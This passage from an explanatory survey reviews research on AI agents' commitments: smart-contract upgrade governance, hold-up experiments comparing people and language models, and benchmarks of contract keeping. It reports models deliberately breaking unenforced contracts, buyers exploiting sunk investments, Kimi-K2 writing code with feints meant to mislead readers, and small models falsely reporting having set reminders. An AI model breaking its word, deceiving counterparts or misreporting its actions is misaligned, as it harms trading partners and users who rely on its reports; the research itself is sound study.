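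Developers want the power to replace a contract's code because they cannot otherwise repair its faults. *Bridging Immutability with Flexibility* (Hossain, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes permanence as a source of trust but an obstacle to fixing defects, and proposes a way to replace the code without a separate proxy. If The DAO's code had been replaceable, its managers might have repaired it without a fork, but investors would have had to trust the managers.

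*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counted 83,085 contracts on Ethereum and BSC, another large blockchain, that had changed their code through this kind of redirection. The count leaves out contracts whose controllers could change them but never have. *UPC Sentinel* (2025) cites an earlier study of 50 million Ethereum contracts, which found that developers were deploying proxies increasingly often. Dividing 83,085 by 50 million would give a misleading estimate of the proportion of contracts that can change, because the datasets differ and many contracts are copies or hold no money. The money at stake is a better guide to how much upgrades matter, and *UPC Sentinel* also cites work showing that upgradeable contracts manage billions of dollars.

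The strength of an upgradeable contract depends on who can upgrade it. According to *UPC Sentinel*, a 2022 study found that single accounts and multi-signature wallets, which require several people to approve a change, controlled a significant number of these contracts. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) calls it bad governance for one account to control an application with thousands of users, and treats how developers govern upgrades as a question that needs better automated tools. On rollups, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, foundations and member organisations usually hold the keys, according to *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025). They often act through a Security Council, a small committee that can change contracts in an emergency.

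An AI agent that offers a smart contract as proof of its commitment therefore also has to show who can upgrade the contract. B can check this more easily than it can check a neural network, because the code and the controlling address are public. But B cannot tell from an address who owns it, so three keys that seem to belong to three people could all belong to A's owner.

The parties can also share the power to upgrade the software. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) describes a system for organisations that already cooperate. One of them proposes new code, each tests it for harm to its own interests, and they vote on the blockchain. A delay before the change takes effect gives any of them time to withdraw its money. If the rules require a unanimous vote, the software lets the parties renegotiate only by mutual consent. If a majority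 is enough, the others can impose new terms on a dissenter, whose only protection is to leave. Leaving may protect someone with money on deposit, but not someone who has done the work and is waiting to be paid.

### Whether a blockchain can rule out renegotiation

Holden and Malani (2021), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, argue that smart contracts could provide the commitment that ordinary contracts lack. Hold-up occurs when one party makes an investment that is useful only in this deal, and the other then refuses to perform without better terms. Their classic example is a 1902 American case, *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*. Fishermen the company had hired in San Francisco reached Alaska and then refused to work unless it raised their pay. The company's local manager agreed, but the court later held that the company did not owe the increase.

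Economists have designed contracts that prevent hold-up, but these work only if the parties cannot escape their terms. A common device is liquidated damages, a sum the parties agree in advance that whoever breaches will owe. Holden and Malani point out that courts dislike such clauses and that parties can renegotiate them. A smart contract could collect the damages without a court.

Davis's web developer example, with invented numbers, shows how this might work. Suppose the developer still has to spend 60 to finish the site and will receive 50 on delivery. It would lose 10 by finishing and nothing by stopping, so it can credibly threaten to stop unless the retailer pays more. Suppose instead that at the start it had deposited 50 in a smart contract that pays the retailer if the site is late. Stopping would then cost it 50, so it would rather finish, and the retailer can ignore the threat.

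The deposit makes the threat not credible, so the retailer has no reason to agree to a higher price, and the deposit does not need to prevent renegotiation. Holden and Malani make the stronger claim that blockchains can make original contracts "unable to be renegotiated". This is harder to defend when both parties want a change.

The side contract that defeats the original version of Attar and colleagues' mechanism works here too. If a smart contract pays the web developer's visitor bonus, the developer can agree, once the site is finished, to accept a flat fee in exchange for handing over whatever the program pays. The program would still run exactly as written, and an ordinary court would have no obvious reason not to enforce the side contract.

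*Smart contracts and transaction costs* points out, though not specifically about Holden and Malani's proposal, that parties to a smart contract may use pseudonyms, so a bad reputation may not follow anyone who misbehaves. Even if this makes them hesitate to rely on each other's promise to swap payments later, they can renegotiate through a second smart contract that takes both payments and exchanges them. Two AI agents could write one in seconds, so blockchains also make commitments easier to undo.

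A judge who considers a payment unlawful can also order the recipient to return it, even if the program cannot reverse it. Holden and Malani recognise that courts may resist smart contracts, but argue that they may accept them when sophisticated parties have chosen to bind themselves in advance. This prediction runs against the rule that parties can always agree to change their contract. The two economists disclosed that both had consulted for a blockchain start-up and that Malani advised a blockchain company, and stated that neither tie affected the question of contract modification.

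### Who could still reopen each commitment

The table compares these devices by who could undo a commitment, assuming that the agent has no access to the keys that control the software and that it has no exploitable faults.

| | The agent alone | Its owner alone | Both parties together | The enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock run by an outside host | Cannot, if isolation holds | Cannot change the terms or recover what the Airlock holds, but can act outside it | Can make a side agreement, or use an amendment tool if the contract has one | The host can shut it down |
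| Smart contract with fixed code | Cannot | Cannot | Can swap payments through a second contract | Most of the network must agree to a fork |
| Smart contract with replaceable code | Cannot | Can, if the owner holds the upgrade key | Can swap payments, or ask the key holders for new code | The key holders can change it, and there may be only one |

An owner who binds its own assistant and also hosts the Airlock can undo the arrangement at will. The arrangement is good enough for an owner who wants protection from the assistant's mistakes, but it would not persuade B that A's owner will stand firm.

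Combining an Airlock with a smart contract reduces the enforcer's power. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a blockchain could handle an Airlock's payments. The parties could keep the 300 euros in a smart contract with fixed code, which would pay the agency if the Airlock confirmed that the work was complete and otherwise refund the family after 30 days. A host who shut down the Airlock could still stop the agency from being paid, but could no longer trap the money. The family and the agency could still settle privately on other terms. The self-revealing mechanism is meant to deter such offers, but it would need a private record of the worker's report, whereas both parties can read the Airlock's log.

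## Experiments on contracts that can be reopened

A ban on renegotiation is worth enforcing only if the parties would otherwise reopen their deal. Economic models assume they will whenever both would gain. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) tested this assumption on people. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same choices to two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

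Both experiments concern a form of hold-up in which the party that has not invested takes the benefit by pushing down the price.

### A price settled after the money is spent

A seller has a unit that only one buyer wants. It is worth 10 to the buyer as it stands and nothing to the seller. Before any sale, the seller can spend 8 to adapt the unit for the buyer, which raises its value to the buyer to 22. Adapting it creates a net gain of 4. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but a court could not verify this, so no contract can make the price depend on adaptation. The amounts were euros for the human participants and thousands of dollars for the models.

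Buyer and seller begin by deciding whether to take part, or whether to sign the contract on offer. If either declines, both get 0. The seller then decides whether to adapt the unit. What happens next depends on the contract:

- **No contract.** The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it.
- **Fixed price.** The sale goes ahead automatically at 15.
- **Option.** The buyer may buy at 15. If it does not, no sale can ever take place.
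- **Renegotiable option.** The buyer may buy at 15, or let the option lapse and name its own price, which the seller accepts or rejects.

Economists predict the outcome by working backwards from the last move. Suppose there is no contract and the seller has already spent 8 to adapt the unit. If the buyer offers 1, the seller ends with −7 by accepting and −8 by rejecting, so it accepts. The buyer can also get an unadapted unit for 1. The seller therefore earns −7 if it adapts the unit and 1 if it does not, so it does not adapt it.

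With a fixed price, the seller collects 15 whether or not it spends the 8, so it doesn't spend it. The buyer refuses to sign because it would be paying 15 for a unit worth 10.

When the option can't be renegotiated, the buyer pays 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10. The seller earns 7 by adapting the unit and nothing otherwise, so it adapts. Renegotiation removes the seller's assurance of being paid 15 for an adapted unit. The buyer would gain 7 by paying that price, but 21 by letting the option lapse and offering 1, which the seller will accept, as it would with no contract.

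| | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it does not | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −7 | 1 | No adaptation |
| Fixed price | 7 | 15 | Buyer refuses to sign |
| Option | 7 | 0 | Adaptation |
| Renegotiable option | −7 | 1 | No adaptation |

A buyer that lets the option lapse is not reneging, because an option gives it the right to buy but no duty to. The later sale is a renegotiation. The seller consents because 1 is better than nothing, and this consent destroys its incentive to invest.

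Both sides can gain by ruling out the later sale. Suppose the option price were 11 instead of 15. If the buyer could not reopen the deal, the seller would adapt and earn 3, and the buyer would earn 11. If the buyer could reopen it, the seller would not adapt and would earn 1, and the buyer would earn 9. But at a price of 15, the buyer earns 7 under the strict option, so it would rather keep the right to reopen.

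Some hold-up problems can be solved without banning renegotiation. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, show that simple option contracts can produce efficient investment if the seller has the right to decide whether to deliver and courts can verify delivery. Yao and colleagues explain that such options protect an investment that raises the investor's own value. Suppose the seller could spend 8 to cut its production cost from 12 to 0, and had the right to deliver at 15. It would earn 7 by investing and 3 otherwise, and it could ignore any lower offer. The same right would not help in the adaptation game, because the seller could deliver an unadapted unit and still collect 15. The experiments therefore test a case in which a renegotiable contract should, in theory, be useless.

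### What people did

People did not behave as the theory predicts. In the experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, sellers adapted in 22 of 53 pairs (41.5%) with no contract, 43 of 64 (67.2%) with the renegotiable option, and 50 of 55 (90.9%) with the strict option. Even with a fixed price, where adapting simply costs the seller 8, 15 of 64 pairs (23.4%) signed and ended with an adapted unit. Each pair played once, and the percentages count pairs that declined to take part as pairs in which the seller did not adapt.

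Allowing renegotiation lowered investment by 24 points compared with the strict option contract, but the renegotiable contract still raised investment by 26 points over having no contract. The usual margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 18 points either way, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The whole experiment had 960 participants. An earlier version of the work, *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* by Schmitz and Hoppe, reports the same benefit from option contracts with 490 participants, but it is part of the same project and so is not an independent replication.

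A buyer who cares about the seller's payoff will offer more than 1, but Hoppe and Schmitz argue that fairness cannot explain the difference between no contract and the renegotiable option. In both, the buyer can name any price after the seller has invested, so a fair-minded buyer should be equally generous. They suggest that the contract acts as a reference point, an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. People who have signed a contract naming a price of 15 come to regard 15 as what the seller is owed. A buyer may feel bound to pay it, and a seller offered 1 may refuse out of resentment, giving up only 1 while the buyer loses 21.

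The effect need not be strong to change a seller's decision. Suppose a seller expects a buyer to pay either 15 or 1 for an adapted unit, and 1 for an unadapted one, and let *q* be the chance of 15. Adapting is worthwhile if

15*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) − 8 > 1,

which requires *q* to be above about 57%. A contract that moves a seller's estimate from 50% to 60% is therefore enough to change what she does, even if four buyers in ten would still exploit her.

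Hoppe and Schmitz say only that their finding "might be attributed" to reference points. Other experiments support the idea more directly. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) compared buyers and sellers who renegotiated an existing contract with others who bargained without one but had the same alternatives if talks failed. The contract changed what people asked for. *To Choose or Not to Choose* (Erlei and Reinhold, 2012) repeated an earlier experiment on how flexible and rigid contracts shape what people feel entitled to. It found reference-point effects again, but its participants differed substantially from the original ones in how often or how hard they retaliated by performing badly. So the sense of entitlement seems fairly robust, but the retaliation that might enforce it is less predictable.

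### What the models did

Yao and colleagues wrote 96 business scenarios. In one, a vendor can adapt a seawater treatment unit to fit filter collars built into an aquarium's tank walls. Each scenario had five versions, one for each of the four contracts and a control that mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted but non-binding price. They ran every version with Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol playing both parts, for a total of 1,440 games, or 288 per version.

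Each model received the full rules and an instruction to maximise the profit of the firm it represented. It also received the other side's moves, but not the other side's reasoning. The results matched the theory in every game.

| | Pairs of people in which the seller adapted | Pairs of models in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 22 of 53 (41.5%) | 0 of 288 |
| Quoted price of 15, binding nobody | Not tested | 0 of 288 |
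| Fixed price | 15 of 64 (23.4%) | 0 of 288 |
| Option | 50 of 55 (90.9%) | 288 of 288 |
| Renegotiable option | 43 of 64 (67.2%) | 0 of 288 |

With a fixed price, every buyer refused to sign. In the games with no contract, with the quoted price, or with the renegotiable option, buyers almost always offered 0 or 1 for the unadapted unit, and every game ended in a sale. One Opus seller refused to adapt, explaining that the buyer would do better to decline the option and offer about 0, and that the seller would accept such an offer.

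No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so these games could not show how a buyer would treat one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore asked the buyers separately, in 768 cases covering both adapted and unadapted units. No buyer offered more than $1,000 for an adapted unit, although it was worth $22,000, or $66,000 in scenarios with all amounts tripled. None exercised the renegotiable option. A seller that adapted and then accepted such an offer would have lost nearly the whole cost of adapting, so the sellers' pessimism was justified.

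The probe is the clearest evidence that these models lack the restraint that partly protected human sellers. The buyer had signed a contract at a price of 15 and the seller had already spent the money, yet the buyer offered almost nothing. A person might reject an offer of 1 out of anger, and a buyer who feared this would offer more. Sellers in the main games accepted tiny offers for unadapted units, but Yao and colleagues did not test whether a seller that had spent 8 and faced a loss would do the same.

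The 288 identical results for each contract are also weaker evidence than 288 independent human decisions would be. The scenarios differ in setting, wording and scale, but the underlying game is always the same, and a model that reasons the same way each time will tend to give the same answer. The result is precise for these two models in this game but provides little evidence about others. Sol took part in every pairing, so Opus never played against itself.

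Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the human participants played for their own money, while the models represented firms and earned nothing. A human purchasing manager told to maximise a firm's profit might also offer less than a student playing for herself. Nobody has run the experiment with people in that role, so part of the gap between people and models may come from the role.

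### Removing the instruction to maximise profit

Yao and colleagues tested one part of that explanation by deleting the sentence that told each model to maximise profit. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue with and without adapting, a request that might have prompted the calculation. They ran 1,152 games with the no-contract, option and renegotiable versions, half with the instruction and half without.

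Sellers again adapted in every game with the strict option and in no game with the other two, and buyers again offered 0 or 1 for an adapted unit. The models were therefore willing to exploit the seller's investment without being told to maximise profit.

The prompts in this test still had a commercial frame. They described each model as a firm's sales or procurement agent, and one of the two wordings stated the payoffs as profit. Agents might behave differently if their owners told them to treat suppliers fairly or to keep to the spirit of what they had signed, but such instructions have not been tested in this game.

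### Calculation or recall

Hold-up is a standard topic in economics courses, so the models may have learned the expected answers from their training data. A model that has memorized that options protect investment, and that renegotiation removes that protection, would produce the pattern in the table without working out the answers.

To check, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the familiar answer became wrong. With the original numbers, a seller could decide correctly about the strict option by checking only whether the option price exceeds the cost of adapting, or only whether it exceeds the unit's unadapted value. The strict option requires both conditions, and the price must also be below the adapted value.

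In some of the new games, adapting the unit cost the seller 8, the option price was 10, and the unit was worth 14 unadapted and 42 adapted. The buyer would pay 10 even for an unadapted unit, so adapting it would only cut the seller's profit from 10 to 2. All 48 sellers that faced this kind of choice left the unit unadapted, although the option price was higher than the cost of adapting.

In other games, the seller could win the sale by adapting, but only at a loss. In one, adapting cost 30 and the option price was 21, while the unit was worth 17 to the buyer unadapted and 63 adapted. Both sides earn 0 from such a contract if they play well, so signing it makes no difference to them, and every Sol seller declined. Only nine games, all with Opus as seller, reached the decision to adapt, so the evidence here is thinner. Opus did not adapt in any of them.

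These games rule out the crudest forms of recall for the strict option but not for the renegotiable one. Theory predicts no adaptation under the renegotiable option whatever the numbers are, so a seller that had simply memorised "renegotiation destroys the incentive" would pass. The buyers' offers in the probe make memorisation less likely, since they show that the models would carry out the exploitation the sellers expected.

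A small rule change would supply the missing test. In the renegotiable version, the buyer permanently loses the option once it declines. The new rule would let it still pay 15 after the seller rejected a lower offer. If the unit were adapted, a buyer whose offer of 1 had failed would then pay 15, since a gain of 7 is better than nothing. The seller, knowing this, would reject anything below 15. If the unit were unadapted, the buyer would never pay 15, so the seller would have to take 1. Adapting would earn the seller 7 instead of 1, so it should adapt even though the buyer can reopen the deal. This prediction is an inference from the game's payoffs. Models that had merely learned to distrust renegotiation would not adapt.

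The example also shows that the strict option works because it sets the terms of the last chance to trade. If that last chance is a purchase at 15, the seller can refuse every lower offer made before it, but if it is an offer the buyer writes, the seller has to accept whatever the buyer proposes. Contract theorists have disagreed about which ending is more realistic, because a buyer may be able to wait until an option expires and then negotiate again.

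### When the investor names the price

Hold-up should disappear if the party that invests also sets the price, because it then keeps the value it creates. Yao and colleagues tested this by having the model act as a buyer that chose one of four investment levels, with an automated pricing program as the seller. In one case, a film studio's contract was worth 80, 145, 167.5 or 172.5 at levels 0 to 3, and each level cost 15 more than the one below.

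When the studio named the price, the program would accept as little as 0.5. The studio's profit was 79.5, 129.5, 137 or 127 at investment levels 0 to 3, so level 2 was best. When the program named the price, it took all but 0.5 of the value, so any investment lost money. Opus and Sol made the best choice in all 768 decisions, investing at level 2 when they set the price and not investing when the program did.

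Two smaller models did much worse when they held the bargaining power. The best attainable profit averaged 137, and Claude Haiku 5.5 fell short of it by an average of 31.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna by 88.9. Luna's shortfall arose mostly because it offered far more than the minimum the program would have accepted. Telling the models exactly how the program would respond cut the average shortfalls to 5.1 for Haiku and 37.2 for Luna.

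Neither small model played the main hold-up game, but the result suggests that behaviour in that game may depend on capability. A buyer that overpays by mistake protects its supplier's investment as well as a generous one does. If that protection comes from error, it will shrink as models improve. Yao and colleagues cite related work that supports this. In one study, models given stronger reasoning prompts divided a sum of money more as theory predicts than as people do. In another, by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, models acting as employers chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often relied on a promised bonus, and reasoning models did so even more.

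### Other experiments, and dealings that continue

Yao and colleagues collected their data in October 2026, so other researchers have had almost no time to repeat the experiment. Related studies of language models mostly look at stages of a deal other than renegotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines how agents reach a supply contract when one side has private information, and Wyse and colleagues let agents write their own enforceable contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) lists renegotiation as a topic its benchmark does not cover. Only one study of one game therefore supports the claim that models reopen deals ruthlessly.

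That game is played once, and the prompts told the models that the parties would never meet again. Most firms deal with their suppliers repeatedly, and a buyer with a record of reopening contracts may find that nobody will invest for it. How much repeated dealing helps depends on the price. Suppose the parties agree on 11 for each adapted unit, and a seller that is cheated once never adapts again but still sells unadapted units for 1. A buyer that reopens the deal gains 10 at once, earning 21 instead of 11, but earns 2 less on every later purchase. It should keep to the price only if it expects more than five further deals. At a price of 15, the buyer earns 7 from each adapted unit and 9 from each unadapted one, so refusing to adapt would not punish it, and the seller would have to threaten to stop selling altogether.

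A human seller used to buyers who feel bound by a signed price might adapt the unit for an AI buyer and then be offered only 1. The human results suggest that about two in three sellers would invest under such a contract, and the probe suggests that nearly all of them would lose most of the 8 they invested. No experiment has paired people with models in this game, and people who knew they were facing a machine might be more careful.

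### Tools the players did not have

The players could not bind themselves in either experiment. The announced rules barred any sale after an option lapsed, and the players could not test or evade this restriction. Outside the laboratory, someone has to enforce it. Yao and colleagues recommend an option that excludes renegotiation, but only if the parties can commit to the exclusion. An Airlock or smart contract could enforce the exclusion for a unit that it controls, such as a software key, by releasing the key only for 15. A private promise by the seller to refund part of the price would undermine this arrangement less easily than it undermines others. The buyer might demand a refund of 14 before paying, but its threat to walk away would not be credible, because it gains 7 by paying in full. The arrangement fails if the seller can hand over a second copy of the key, since the buyer could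 then let the option lapse and bargain for the copy.

Agents that can read each other's code might not need outside software. Suppose a buyer shows the seller a program that will pay 11 for an adapted unit and 1 for any other. The seller should adapt, and both sides do better than under the renegotiable option. The buyer has a reason to offer this commitment openly, so both sides would help to verify it.

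But once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer's owner could gain 10 by swapping in a program that offers 1. The seller could instead bind itself with a program that rejects any price below 11 for an adapted unit. If the buyer believed the seller was bound, it would pay 11. The buyer could respond by giving its own agent a budget of 1 that nobody can raise in time. If the seller learns of the budget before adapting the unit, it doesn't adapt it, and they trade at 1. If it learns afterwards, its program rejects the offer, the seller loses 8, and the buyer goes without a unit worth 22.

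## Experiments on whether language-model agents keep their commitments

In the hold-up game, the rules enforced whatever contract the two models had signed, so neither could break it. The buyer pushed down the price by renegotiating with the seller's consent. In most other experiments on language models and commitment, agents can break their word on their own or promise something they have no means of doing, but they can't agree to change a deal. These failures need different remedies. A penalty may deter an agent that would rather not pay, but it won't deter one that has no money or stop two parties from agreeing to cancel their contract.

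### A contract that nobody enforces

The most direct test is to have models sign a contract and see whether they carry it out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* does this with a game called ContractSim. One model plays a customer who wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and another plays the caterer. They negotiate in ordinary English for up to 50 rounds, then perform the contract over eleven weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even ones. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, suppliers send less than the caterer ordered, and stock spoils, and only the caterer sees this. Nobody enforces the contract, and the two models cannot communicate after signing.

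The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in all nine pairings, in six versions of the game, three times each. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 produced a contract. Without uncertainty, the contracts were fairly close to the best available. In one of the two most uncertain versions, only three pairings reached contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. Across all versions, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off.

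The models also did worse than a simple bargaining rule. The rule starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. It accepts any offer that meets the current target, and otherwise proposes a random variation on the other side's last offer. The comparison somewhat favours the rule. The researchers ran it with many settings and plotted the best contracts it reached, while the result for each pair of models is an average of three negotiations.

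To study performance separately, the researchers generated 180 contracts and had each model carry them out with a program as its partner. The program kept its side of the contract until the model broke a term, and then stopped. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment once the caterer had delivered everything. It kept 83% of its terms up to any breach by the caterer, consistent with paying five of six instalments, and earned about 6% more than a customer program that honoured the contract. Withholding the final payment is close to the most profitable way to treat such a partner, because by the last week the caterer has nothing left to withhold.

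Caterers broke the contract less often. As the caterer, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. In one game, Claude Opus 5 deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients.

Some of these breaches could have been accidents, since a caterer whose tomatoes spoil may be unable to deliver. But the models broke contracts about as often when an honest player had a 95% chance of being able to perform as when it had a 55% chance. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate, so nearly half of the caterers' breaches may have been mistakes or bad luck.

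When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the share of games with a breach fell sharply, to between 3% and 13%. An owner can therefore largely stop a model from reneging, but the models given these instructions also earned less. Caterers given both instructions earned substantially less than a program that honoured its contracts.

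The ban on communication probably makes the caterers breach more often. Suppose the remaining payments total 10, finishing the deliveries would cost the caterer 14, and the deliveries are worth 24 to the customer. In an ordinary business relationship, the caterer would ask for more, and a payment of 16 would leave both better off than if the deliveries stopped. In ContractSim, the caterer can only deliver at a loss or stop. Allowing renegotiation would invite the bluff that worried Davis, because the customer cannot see ingredient prices and a caterer with costs of 8 could claim that they were 14. Renegotiation would not help with customers that withhold the final payment, since a customer that already has its food has no reason to agree to a new deal.

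Parties can also write adjustments into the contract at the start. ContractSim can interpret clauses that carry a shortfall over to the next week, reduce the payment for a short delivery or allow substitute dishes. The models included such clauses only when the researchers prompted them to. Even then, the clauses barely raised the chance that the parties could satisfy the contract, and adding them to the generated contracts did not make the models keep their commitments more often.

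### Contracts that a program carries out

If models renege when nobody stops them, enforcement should help. Wyse and colleagues tested this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 coloured squares. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, since the first and last squares are green. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores nothing. Both players can finish without the other's help on 20 of the 80 boards, neither can on another 20, and only Red can on the remaining 40.

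In the main version, players promise to pay for each other's later moves instead of exchanging chips, and they can refuse when the time comes. Without contracts, the six models failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include players that had run out of chips as well as players that chose not to pay, although running out should be rare with 14 chips and short routes.

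Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms.

- **Squares, in code.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A judge model turns the agreement into a structured list, and both must accept it. A program then moves the chips automatically, and a player that cannot supply a chip it owes scores 0.
- **Squares, in English.** The players negotiate in the same way, but nobody writes a list. At each move, the judge model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers the square. If it does, the chip moves automatically.
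- **Points, in code.** Each player can promise up to 20 points to the other, payable automatically if the promising player reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players swap chips immediately. The table gives the share of games in which both players finished, averaged over the models.

| | Players promise to pay later | Players swap chips at once |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 65% |
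| Squares, in code | 79% | 71% |
| Squares, in English | 57% | 53% |
| Points, in code | 62% | 66% |

The coded contract over squares added 19 percentage points when players had to rely on promises, but only 6 when they could swap chips immediately. This fits the idea that the contract helps by preventing reneging, because an immediate swap leaves no promise to break. The smaller gain is uncertain, since the margin of error on each average is about 4 points.

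The benefit varied by model. In the version with promises, the share of games in which both players finished rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for Qwen-3-235B and from 26% to 68% for Qwen-3-30B. It changed by 4 points or less for the other three models. Two of those three usually finished without a contract, but Llama 4 Scout did not benefit even though it broke about half its promises.

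The English contract also moved chips automatically but did no better than having no contract, so enforcement alone does not explain the results. Errors by the judge do not seem to explain them either, since only three of the 1,155 contract moves it approved were wrong. The models apparently treated a vague English agreement as if it had settled everything. On boards where neither player could finish alone, the agreements usually covered slightly too few squares, so the players still needed to trade. They proposed an average of 3.0 further arrangements per game with a coded contract but 1.4 with an English one. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as their reason 94% of the time with the English version, compared with 74% with the coded one.

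Even with contracts, players also missed some deals that would have benefited both. Suppose that Red can finish alone with 70 points and Blue needs two red chips. Supplying them costs Red 10 points, so Red has no reason to help. But if Blue promises Red 15 points for reaching the goal, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65 instead of nothing. The points contract makes Blue's promise binding, which gives Red a reason to supply the chips even though Red's own promise is not binding. Yet on boards where only Red could finish alone, both players scored more than they could have alone in only 10% of games with the points contract, 6% with the coded contract over squares, and none without a contract. The coded contract over squares raised Blue's average score by 68% on these boards but made no significant difference to Red's, so Red had little reason to want it.

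All six models date from 2025, each played only against itself, and five of them played each board once per contract. The players could add trades to a signed contract, but Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation to future work. CT-Bench therefore measures how much a contract helps when neither player can break it and the two cannot agree to cancel it.

### Programs that the other side can read

Program games are based on the premise that an agent might not need an outside enforcer if the other side can read the program that will act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can make use of this.

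They first checked whether models understand strategic code. They asked twelve models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it was not simply recognising famous strategies by name. Other models did much worse when they had to answer without reasoning step by step, and Mistral Small scored 40%.

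In the earlier example with the same payoffs, a disguised program that refuses to share was unprofitable if its opponent detected it at least half the time. The 84% accuracy is above that threshold, but it is an average over programs whose authors were not trying to fool a language model. The benchmark also covers only opponents that always cooperate, so a program that retaliates against cheats gets the same label as one that forgives everything. It therefore doesn't test whether a program will punish a cheat, which is what a counterpart most needs to know.

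Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play games in matches of ten stages. At each stage, both sides submitted a program, and the two programs, which could read each other's code, played ten rounds of a game. Each side saw the other's previous program and the results so far before writing its next one. The researchers gave the model one of three aims: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other, which lowers the owner's score.

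Programs with the cooperative aim mostly guarded against being exploited, and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Those with the deceptive aim most often tried to exploit the other program, and only they regularly included feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead a reader. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs' strategies. The deceptive programs did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten stages and settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. They therefore punished cheating by reacting to the opponent's moves rather than its code.

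Programs read the opponent's code much less after the first stage. This is probably because the game was repeated, so a program could respond to a betrayal in the next round and had little need to predict it. A single-round game would better test whether models can use readable code to bind themselves. Each program was also binding for only one stage of ten rounds, after which its author could replace it without the other side's consent.

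The researchers also calculated which aims would spread if types that score above average became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their scores displaced the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could be stable. The calculation uses one model's average scores in two games whose rules the researchers fixed. The Coin Game result gives some reason to doubt that cooperative programs will win out by themselves, and the difference between the games shows how much the outcome depends on the setting.

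### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

A chatbot that says it will remind someone tomorrow may not run again until that person writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends on the agent's setup when it makes the promise, so an observer does not have to wait to see whether the agent acts.

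The researchers sent 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest setup, the models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. They failed in 46% of their responses. In 37% they made an empty commitment, and in another 9% they reported doing something that had not happened, such as setting a reminder. People who checked a sample of the labels found that the automatic checker flagged too many replies, and correcting for this gives a failure rate of at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, the larger model that played the hold-up game, failed in only 4% of responses and usually told the user that it could not do the task. The 4% figure needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the answers.

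Telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut their failures to 25%, but did not help when they had a scheduling tool. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, agents with the tool did not use it for 8% of the promises that required it, even though it would have let them keep those promises.

These promises were made to users, not to rivals in a negotiation, but the same fault would weaken a threat or a guarantee. An agent makes no real commitment when it promises a refund next week but will not be running then. A counterpart could discover this from a list of the agent's tools and schedule, but that check would show only whether the agent could keep its word. In ContractSim, the customers could usually have made the final payment, but GPT-5.6 Sol typically kept the money.

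### Tests of agreeing to reopen

The table compares what agents could do in each experiment, including the hold-up game with a renegotiable option.

| Experiment | Break a commitment alone | Promise something it may be unable to do | Change a deal by consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractSim | Yes | Yes, if supplies run short | No |
| CT-Bench without a contract | Yes | Yes, if its chips run out | Can add trades |
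| CT-Bench with squares in code | No | Yes, and then it scores 0 | Can add trades but not cancel |
| Program games | Yes, by replacing its program at the next stage | No | No |
| Follow-up requests | Yes, by not using the tool | Yes | No |
| Renegotiable option | No | No | Yes |

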